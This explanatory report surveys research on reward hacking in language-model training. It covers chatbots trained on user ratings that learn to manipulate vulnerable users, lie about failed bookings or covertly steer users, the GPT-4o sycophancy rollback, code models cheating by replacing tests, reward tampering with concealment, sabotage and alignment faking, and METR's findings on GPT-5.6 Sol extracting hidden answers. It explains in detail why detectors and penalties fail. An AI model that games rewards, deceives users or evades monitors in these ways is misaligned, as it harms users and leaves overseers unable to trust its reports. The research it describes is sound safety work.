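Companies can also train chat assistants on user approval, for example by treating a thumbs-up as a reward. This feedback is free and plentiful, but users sometimes approve of replies that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such users, and whether a second AI model can filter harmful examples out of its training data.

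### Simulated users and their ratings

The researchers built four settings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them. In therapy-talk, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drug use, and often wants permission to give in. In action-advice, the user is considering a harmful step for the first time, such as skipping medication. In political-questions, the user asks about politics in a way that reveals their own views. In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always fails, and the user cannot see the error message.

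A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, following instructions about what that user wanted. In the overspending version of therapy-talk, for example, some users "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while others wanted it to tell them not to. Williams and colleagues call the first kind of user gameable, meaning that harmful replies can win that user's approval. In booking-assistance, the model was told that the user doesn't like errors.

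The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the policy held new conversations, and the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of them as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two replies to the same prompt. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

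When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot told a chef with a history of overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. The advice chatbot encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. When a search for film festival tickets failed, the booking chatbot invented a $50 weekend pass and offered to book it. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

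The settings rewarded harmful behaviour by design. The booking tool always failed, which no real one does, and users in action-advice always enjoyed the harmful step if they took it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. The result is still informative because safety training did not stop the policy from finding replies that contradicted that training.

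### Harm aimed at a few users

Most people who ask a therapist about drug use probably don't want encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated therapy-talk with mixtures of gameable and non-gameable users, and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. One trained model told a man described as independent that it was time to explore the causes of his anger. When the notes described the same man as gullible, it told him that his staff were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

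The chatbot can learn to target gameable users even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In further experiments, half the users were gameable. In one, the only clue was that gameable users liked red while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than in the original set-up. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

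These follow-ups do not show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from such faint clues. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) are more careful in the conference version, where they tie the 2% result to notes that reveal which users are gameable. A companion post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. If so, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could learn to target a very small minority.

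Targeted harm is hard to find by sampling. If the chatbot harms every gameable user and they make up 2% of users, 100 random conversations will contain about two harmful ones. Public benchmarks were even worse at detecting this harm. The table gives the benchmark scores that Williams and colleagues report for models trained on therapy-talk; lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy when answering questions | Toxicity |
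|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Trained with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The last row comes from an attempt to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary harmlessness data into each round. The added data barely reduced harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when it made up most of the training examples, but it gave the model better benchmark scores than it had before training. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the safety data had worked.

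### What the veto did in each setting

The main safeguard was a GPT-4o-mini judge that read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones so that they could not serve as positive examples. Williams and colleagues tried one version with a short general instruction, one with a long list of principles in the style of Constitutional AI, and one that rated conversations from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. This last filter was strict, since the untrained model was already at about that level in therapy-talk, according to the companion post. In a fourth version, they used vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them.

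The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem.

| Setting | Learned without a veto | Result with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Encouraging drug use, theft and violence | The judge caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them |
| Political-questions | Agreeing with extreme views | As in therapy-talk |
| Booking-assistance | Claiming that failed bookings had worked | Lying stopped, and the chatbot steered users away from booking instead |
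| Action-advice | Leaving out risks, so that more users took the harmful step | The judge missed much of the harm, which stayed common in the conversations it passed |

The booking-assistance task is the closest match to the sales agent that replaced outright lies with hints. When asked about the film festival, the chatbot trained with a veto did not invent a pass or mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a ticket. The user still does not learn that the search failed, and is less likely to find out later than a user with a false booking, who discovers it at the door. The shift from lies to hints appeared under all four versions of the veto.

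The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still missed the steering. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the measurements that revealed the steering when asked specifically how far the chatbot was nudging the user not to book. The judge therefore seems to have missed it at least partly because it was asked a broad question about harm. A developer can make the question more specific, but only after somebody has noticed the new behaviour and thought to ask about it.

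Because the same model applied the veto and measured harm, any harm it still failed to recognize would also be missing from the measurements, so the veto may have worked less well than it appears. For action-advice, the measure was instead how often the simulated user went on to take the harmful step.

The chatbot may not have steered users away deliberately to escape the veto. The researchers asked some trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. In one example, a user who wanted to fly to Bali was worried about monkeys at the temples. The veto-trained model wrote a plan to reassure the user and suggest other dates or destinations, and called this empathy. Its reasoning didn't mention the failed search or a judge. This is weak evidence, because written reasoning can be wrong about what drives a model's output. But selection alone could produce the same behaviour, because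 steering replies still won good ratings once the veto had removed the lies.

Developers could have noticed the failure in therapy-talk by tracking the share of vetoed conversations, which rose during training and eventually reached almost 100%. In booking-assistance, by contrast, a falling number of lies would have looked like success.

### Why removing an example differs from penalising it

The chatbot learned to encourage heroin use even though the judge had removed most such conversations from its training. According to the companion post, users still rated mildly encouraging replies above cautious ones, so the chatbot learned that more encouragement earned higher ratings and began giving replies more extreme than any it had trained on.

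The table compares the advantages that group-relative training would assign to four invented replies to a gambler who wants to bet again. The judge flags only the last reply. The researchers did not use group-relative training here, but it shows the difference clearly.

| Reply | User's rating | Advantage, no safeguard | Advantage, flagged reply removed | Advantage, penalty of 8 for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
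| Advises against betting | 3 | −1.34 | −1.22 | −0.45 |
| Sympathises, without advice | 5 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Hints that one bet may be fine | 7 | +0.45 | +1.22 | +1.34 |
| Tells the gambler to go ahead | 9 | +1.34 | none | −1.34 |

Removing the flagged reply prevents training from reinforcing it directly but doesn't make it less likely. Training still strongly reinforces the hint, and because the same parameters produce every reply, this can make open encouragement more common too. Training with a penalty reinforces the hint just as much, but it also makes open encouragement less likely whenever the judge flags it.

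A filter also becomes less reliable as the policy gets worse. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful conversations and never flags harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 conversations are harmful, 5 harmful ones pass, along with 900 harmless ones. If 970 are harmful, about 49 pass, along with 30 harmless ones, so most of the conversations that pass are harmful. This may have added to the problem in therapy-talk, although the conversations that passed were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output. A filter also discards the 921 conversations that the judge caught, which a penalty would use.

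The penalty loses this advantage if almost all of the policy's replies are harmful, because a fixed penalty cancels out when the judge flags every reply in a group. A filter is safer in that case because it leaves no replies to train on. A penalty therefore has to take effect early, while the policy still writes harmless replies to compare with the harmful ones.

Code-training experiments compare screening with penalties more directly. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the closest thing to a penalty was turning vetoed conversations into negative examples. This had some advantage over a plain veto, as did the 5-point scale, but the benefits were not additive when the two were combined. Using negative examples also could not stop the steering in booking-assistance, because the judge must flag a conversation before it can become one.

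### Similar settings across eleven models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later examined which models are most prone to this sort of harm. They adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users in each setting were gameable. There was no veto or harm penalty, so the only protection was whatever safety training the models already had.

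They used group-relative training with five replies to each prompt. Each run lasted 300 steps and covered 600 prompts. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, took no part in training and gave each reply a harmful exploitation score from 1 to 10. In the two advice settings, this measured how much the reply encouraged the harmful behaviour, and in the political setting how closely it matched the user's ideology. The main result for each model was the largest value during training of

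gap = average score with gameable users − average score with other users

A large gap means the model treats gameable users worse than others, so a model that is equally harmful to everyone has a gap near zero.

To check the scores, the three researchers rated 150 replies without knowing which model had written them or what score they had received. They compared the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with the average of two raters, then compared the third rater with that same average. The rank correlation was 0.83 for the judge and 0.82 for the third rater, and a stricter measure of agreement gave 0.79 and 0.81. The judge therefore agreed with the raters about as closely as they agreed with each other. It was more lenient than the raters in the two advice settings, so Eshuijs and colleagues use its scores to track changes in harm, not to measure how safe a reply is. The raters also knew the hypothesis,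 and outside raters might have disagreed more.

Larger models were safer in one setting and more harmful in the other two. The table gives rank correlations with the gap. A positive number means that harm to gameable users increases with model size or general capability.

| Setting | Model size | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 |

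The therapy and action-advice settings are similar but gave different results, so the researchers changed action-advice step by step to find out why. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. They then added notes describing some users as vulnerable, but the effect was unreliable. When they also removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user, the results approached those of the therapy setting, with larger models causing less harm.

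The paper concludes that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as the role of therapist or a note that someone is vulnerable. But larger models are better at noticing when a user's tone suggests they want approval, and training rewards the models for exploiting this. The evidence is limited to correlations among 11 models, several from the same family.

Despite the paper's title, only the therapy setting separates the effect of safety training from that of model size. There, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been through instruction and safety training. Both became far more harmful to gameable users than the chat models of the same size. Safety training probably explains much of this difference, though the chat models had also learned to follow instructions. In the other two settings, harm increased with model size,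 but all the models had safety training, so the study does not show that safety training itself increased harm there.

Safety training can protect a model by keeping harmful replies out of the five that training compares, so there is nothing harmful to reinforce. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had safety training, but Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a large pool of different prompts, where a rare harmful reply could be selected and treated as a thumbs-up. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why protection seemed weaker in the earlier work. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training their models both ways.

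The protection can also fail partway through training. One 4-billion-parameter model treated both kinds of user alike for the first half of its training, but then the gap rose sharply and ended higher than those of the two smallest models in its family. Some of the models that looked safe after 300 steps might have done the same in a longer run. Neither the models' behaviour before training nor most safety benchmarks, including MACHIAVELLI, predicted which ones would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted harm well in action-advice, less reliably in political questions, and not at all in therapy.

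Harmless replies could also please gameable users. In the two advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn higher ratings, whether or not they encouraged anything harmful. Larger models in the therapy setting often earned high ratings with fairly harmless replies. Harmless replies sometimes earned ratings as high as harmful ones, and in those cases even modest protection against harm was enough.

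### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

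OpenAI changed several things at once in a deployed product and has not published results from training runs leaving out one change at a time. Its account of the causes is therefore an informed judgement by people with access to the data. OpenAI calls this account an early assessment.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first was short and came out on April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

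The second, published on May 2, describes the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had changed how it used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose that the existing rewards give a flattering reply 0.3 points less than a candid one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering reply's reward relative to the candid one's by 0.15 points. With any one change, the candid reply still scores higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.15 points higher. The existing check on flattery is as accurate as before, but it no longer outweighs everything else.

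If so, the policy became flattering because the penalty was too small to matter, rather than because it found flattery its judge could not detect. This is uncertain because OpenAI has not said what the primary signal was or how it scored the flattering replies.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally showed no problem. A small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this trial measured approval, which the update had also trained on, so a more flattering model would be expected to do well. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

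The simulated experiments also raise the question of whether the update harmed some users much more than others. ChatGPT's memory gives it information about individual users, as the notes did in therapy-talk. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a general effect. Neither explanation describes how the behaviour varied between users.

After the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, that it would refine its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its second explanation, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned to let volunteers try some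 models before release. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

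## Penalising cheating in code training

A policy can game a reward for passing tests, although such a reward looks harder to game than a thumbs-up from a user. Developers give the policy a programming problem, run its code through a set of tests and reward it if every test passes. If the training environment has a flaw that lets a program pass without solving the problem, a policy that finds the flaw can earn the full reward by cheating. Like lying in the sales example, cheating is the harm the developers want to reduce, and it also earns task reward.

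### A small model and a flawed test

In December 2025, researchers released an open benchmark for comparing penalties on cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A solution that passed the test earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5. The environment had a deliberate flaw that let the model supply its own version of the test, which would run instead of the real one. The prompt named the test but didn't mention that the model could replace it.

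The researchers also ran each solution through the full set of real tests. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed only the policy's own version of the tests. This gave them an exact measure of the harm, which developers of real systems seldom have.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers in each training step, that is about one every four steps, which was enough for training to reinforce. In every run without a safeguard, cheating answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models cheated in 79% of their answers to new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the test anyway. Models trained without the flaw almost never cheated.

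The main safeguard was a 3-point penalty for any answer a detector flagged. The researchers tried it with five detectors: an exact one that used the real tests, two copies of it with some verdicts deliberately flipped, a probe, and a language-model judge. The probe was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations instead of its code. The researchers ran each setting three times.

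| Detector | Accuracy during training | Cheating after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | About 0% |
| Exact, some verdicts flipped | 90% | 15% on average |
| Exact, more verdicts flipped | 70% | No run above 20% |
| Probe | 80% | 0% |
| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% |

With the exact detector, the models became better at programming than those trained without the flaw, which surprised the researchers. The rest of the table is harder to explain, because the second most accurate detector produced the worst result. The 15% is an average over three runs, and cheating became dominant in only one of them.

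### Why a 90% accurate detector failed

In the failed run, the penalty was the same size as the reward it was meant to outweigh. When the detector caught a cheating answer, the policy lost the 3 points for passing and kept the 0.5 for formatting. An honest wrong answer also earned 0.5. When the detector missed the cheating, the policy kept all 3.5 points. The average reward for cheating was therefore

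0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Being caught cost the policy nothing compared with failing honestly, so cheating was worth trying whenever it expected to fail.

A correct solution still earned far more than 0.8, but the policy could not solve most of the problems. Before training, it succeeded in about 20% of its attempts on the training set. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, it earns 0.5 + 3p on average, which is more than 0.8 only when p is above 10%. Cheating therefore earned more reward on the hardest problems, where the policy was also least likely to find an honest solution to reinforce.

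The worked model's break-even condition leads to the same conclusion. Undetected cheating always passes and a wrong answer always fails, so a penalty equal to the reward makes cheating the worse choice only if the detector is perfect.

A hypothetical group of 16 answers to a very hard problem shows how group-relative training uses these rewards. Ten cheat, and the detector flags nine of them. The other six are honest but wrong.

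| Answers | Reward, penalty of 3 | Advantage | Reward, penalty of 4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 caught cheating | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| 1 missed cheating | 3.5 | +3.87 | 3.5 | +3.40 |
| 6 honest but wrong | 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.5 | +0.38 |

With a penalty of 3, the advantages of the ten cheating answers add up to +1.55, so on balance they push the policy towards cheating. With a penalty of 4, they add up to −2.27. The one missed answer still gets a large positive advantage, but the nine caught ones now outweigh it.

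The records of the real run fit this account. Around step 50, a few cheating answers got past the detector and briefly raised the average reward for cheating above the average for all answers. By about step 100, roughly 20% of the answers were cheating, though the detector was still about as accurate as it had been at the start.

The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.10 and probably prevented the failure. They did not test this, and they expected a larger penalty to do more damage when the detector was wrong. If the detector mistakenly flags a correct solution, a penalty of 3 gives that solution the same reward as a wrong answer, and a penalty of 4 gives it a lower reward than a wrong answer.

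By the same arithmetic, the 70% detector should have failed more badly, since cheating would earn 1.4 on average, but none of its three runs ended with more than 20% cheating. The calculation shows which behaviour training favours once the policy cheats regularly, but the policy starts with a cheating rate of only 0.09%. Whether it comes to cheat regularly depends partly on whether a few early attempts happen to escape the detector. Most runs in the benchmark ended either with almost no cheating or with cheating in 40% to 60% of answers, so three runs per setting are too few to rank the detectors reliably.

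### Low accuracy with little cheating

The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but none of its penalty runs produced more than 3 cheating answers out of about 51,000. Nearly all of its mistakes must therefore have been false alarms. With so few cheating answers, its accuracy is almost no guide to how much cheating it would have missed. The 90% detector was designed to miss about one cheating answer in ten. A developer who chose the more accurate of the two would have picked the 90% detector, which failed.

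The researchers suggest that the probe may have responded to early signs of cheating. If so, some of its apparent mistakes were useful because they discouraged answers that were close to cheating.

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which gave each answer a single yes-or-no verdict. Its accuracy was 67% on examples set aside before training and about 50% during training. But it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, and the penalty still protected the policy.

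That is better than the break-even condition suggests. If the judge flagged 90% of cheating answers and half of all honest ones, a cheating answer would still earn 0.8 on average, but an honest wrong answer would earn −1.0 because false alarms would penalise it too. Training should therefore have strongly favoured cheating.

A possible explanation is that the false alarms fell disproportionately on answers that tampered with the test. In the earlier evaluation, the judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 84% when the researchers counted attempted cheating as cheating, so many of its false alarms were answers that replaced the test but also solved the problem. Penalising these answers teaches the policy not to replace the test, which it must do to cheat. The researchers did not check this explanation, and a judge whose false alarms fell on ordinary solutions might have given no protection.

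The detector's mistakes reduced the policy's coding skill. Across the runs with penalties, the correlation between a detector's accuracy and the policy's final coding performance was 0.75. The penalty applies to a whole answer, so when the detector flags a good program, training discourages even the correct parts. Accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the amount of cheating.

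### Penalties compared with screening

The researchers also tested screening, which removes flagged answers from training without penalising them. Four screening runs ended with more than 20% cheating, as did one penalty run. With the judge, screening failed in two of three runs. The veto in the therapy-talk experiment failed in a similar way.

Even screening with the exact detector left 0.9% cheating. It removed every answer that cheated but kept answers that both solved the problem and replaced the test. These answers became more common during training, and some cheating appeared alongside them. The penalty used the same detector results but left no such cheating.

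Screening can also fail by removing too much. In one run with the probe, screening eventually discarded more than half of the answers. The few cheating answers that remained had a large influence on each update, especially since most honest answers earned little. In the runs where cheating took over, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end, but there were too few such runs to establish why.

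At the same detector accuracy, screening left coding performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than a penalty did, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 4.3. A developer with a poor detector therefore has to choose between a penalty, which suppresses cheating better, and screening, which preserves more coding skill.

### Harmlessness training that does not reach the cheating

These detectors all looked for cheating directly. Developers might not need such a detector if training a model to be honest and harmless in general also keeps it from cheating. Two studies by Anthropic tested versions of this idea.

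In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In early tasks it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it on a task held out of training, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also tried to hide the change. A model not trained on the series never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

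To test whether harmlessness training would reduce reward tampering, the researchers made half of the training prompts ordinary requests to an assistant. A preference model scored the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trained models still tampered with their reward. Retraining a model to stop gaming the early tasks reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

A rate of about 0.14% is low, and the researchers designed the series to encourage gaming. The harmlessness result matters more here than the rate. A model could behave well on ordinary requests and still tamper on an unusual task, so rewarding good behaviour on ordinary requests did little to discourage tampering.

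The second study used more realistic tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be aligned.

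MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked. The researchers had first trained the model on documents about cheating and then in environments chosen for their flaws, so the percentages do not estimate how often this happens in normal development. But the gap between chat and agent behaviour is a more general concern, because it came from a standard kind of safety training.

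### Remedies that worked, and what they fixed

Three remedies worked in the production-environment study. The most direct was to stop the model from learning to cheat, for example by penalising cheating, which also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Another was to vary the safety training so that it covered more than chat.

The third, inoculation prompting, allows the cheating. During training, the developers add an instruction that presents cheating as acceptable, and they remove it before using the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that changing a single line of the prompt in this way reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time in training. Their explanation is that the model then treats cheating as following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to break rules.

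Inoculation prompting therefore addresses the wider effects of cheating and may leave the cheating in place. The Qwen3-4B benchmark tested it for a harder goal, which was to produce a model that doesn't cheat once the instruction is removed. Results varied greatly between runs. Some models rarely cheated afterwards, while others had learned to cheat almost completely. The instruction that protected best also harmed coding performance most.

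Another alternative to a penalty is to confine the cheating to a part of the model that developers can delete. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) direct what the model learns from flagged answers into a designated set of parameters, then remove those parameters after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even cheating that the detectors missed, while the model still learned the intended task. An imperfect detector may therefore be more useful for choosing which parameters to update than for setting the reward. So far, the evidence comes only from small models and simple detectors.

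### Teaching the rule before rewarding the cheating

Developers can also train a model to follow written rules before it encounters a flawed environment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an AI judge to teach it a short constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation. Then they trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

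The coding tasks used to measure the effect of the flawed training had tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original gpt-oss-20b cheated 3% of the time before the flawed training and 38% afterwards. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat.

The researchers then rewarded the model on both the constitution and the coding tasks at the same time. About a quarter of each training step consisted of questions about the rules, including some about not gaming a measure, and the judge graded the answers. This did not reduce cheating. The judge scored what the model wrote about the rule in conversation, not what it did in the coding environments. In terms of the worked model, the judge's detection rate for cheating in those environments was zero. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that more questions,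 or questions set in coding environments, might have worked better.

Even after the flawed training, the models with the constitution cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by its count of grateful phrases. This fits a pattern in which training weakens a rule mainly in situations similar to those in which breaking it was rewarded.

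The remaining cheating was harder to detect on tasks based on real software repositories. The researchers gave records of it to three language-model monitors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 2%. On these tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with the constitution than by models without it. The models with the constitution appear to have cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, so a drop in flags could overstate the drop in cheating.

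In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Seriously harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps. After 120 steps, they were at about the same level as gpt-oss-20b. When the training also rewarded following the constitution on other prompts, they reached 65%. The rise was about as slow in a model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm, so the rule itself does not explain the delay.

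The models with a constitution seemed to have retained their rules. The reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. The paper's title comes from a case in which a model's reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Anyone reading that reasoning could see that something was wrong.

These results all come from one model family at one size, and every coding environment in the flawed training was exploitable. Normal training would include both exploitable and non-exploitable environments, which might make a constitution more likely to remain effective.

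### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward

Penalising a model's visible reasoning can reduce the number of flags without reducing misconduct. Developers would then lose a useful source of evidence while the training record appeared to improve.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment without seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The penalty would then depend on the model's actions, and its reasoning would remain available for monitoring.

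Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders had seen the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. A model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checking during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

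### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Public models also cheat on tests, as small models do in environments with planted flaws. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, reported in June 2026 that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

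The model cheated so much that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. METR usually estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

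The report does not describe the penalties OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show that a particular penalty failed. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The evaluation does show that cheating remained common in one of the most capable models of mid-2026, well after researchers had begun publishing remedies.

METR nevertheless found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It saw OpenAI's noticing and reporting of such problems as a sign that more dangerous tendencies would also come to light, and it credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's reasoning. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling that apart from a real improvement would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems,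 which outside evaluators do not get in a standard pre-release test.

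## Rules and learned judges as penalties on agents' actions

Simple rules can detect some harms without a learned judge. For example, a short program can check a call log to see whether an assistant phoned a customer outside business hours. A penalty based on this check should be harder to game than one based on a language model's assessment of a sales pitch, because the assistant can't change the time of a call by rewording what it says.

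In July 2026, researchers at a company whose AI assistant makes phone calls for its customers published a preprint comparing the two kinds of penalty. They directed and reviewed the work by voice, while the coding agent Claude Code did the planning, programming, experiments and writing. The models had at most 30 billion parameters. Most comparisons rest on only two to five training runs, and results from single runs proved unreliable. In one pilot, a training method appeared 2.4 times as fast as another, but it was slower when the researchers repeated the run with identical settings. They did not test live phone calls, using shell commands, mathematical proofs and simulated customer service instead.

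### A separate channel for the penalty

The method trains the policy on two signals. The first is a reward for the outcome, given once, at the end of an attempt. The second comes from rules that check each action. An action that breaks a rule receives a penalty of λ, and one that complies, such as completing a required identity check, can receive a bonus of β.

The penalty and the credit apply only to the text that produced the action. In the code-training experiments, by contrast, a flag lowered the reward for a whole answer, including its correct parts. Attaching the penalty or credit to the action also speeds up learning. On a chain of file-handling tasks, training needed twice as many attempts when it added the same penalties and credits into one total for the whole attempt.

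The two signals are also normalised separately, which matters most when the task is too hard. Suppose four attempts all fail and break the rules 1, 2, 4 and 5 times. The outcome reward is the same for all four, so it provides no training signal. If each attempt loses a point per violation, the penalty gives them advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training can therefore reduce the policy's violations before any attempt succeeds.

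That is roughly what happened in the shell tasks, where a 4-billion-parameter model did system administration by typing commands. The model broke the rules 0.66 times per episode (one complete attempt) with the penalty, compared with 3.71 times without it. Task success was about equal, and very low in both cases.

The agents' low success rate makes this an easy test for penalties. The researchers argue for penalties because breaking a rule often helps an agent appear to succeed. In the worked model, this extra reward from harm is the left side of the break-even condition, and it is close to zero for an agent that almost never succeeds. Any penalty that falls more heavily on violations than on harmless actions should then reduce violations. The researchers expect the benefit to persist in more capable models but say they still need to test this.

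The result also counts violations of the same rules that the penalty enforced. If a rule listed only one command that deletes a folder, an agent could delete the folder with another command and the count would still fall. Rules for agents do have such gaps. *Checking the Checkers* audited script-based graders for tool use and found exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% across 13 frontier models. Tightening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

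### A fixed rule against a learned critic

The most direct comparison between a rule and a learned judge used a model with 1.7 billion parameters in simulated customer service. The same model served as both policy and critic, so the policy was in effect judging itself. One version of the critic changed as the policy trained, and another stayed frozen. The researchers measured both versions against the rule's verdicts. The rule and the critics all applied penalties only, with no credits for compliance. Each row shows the average of three runs and the spread between them.

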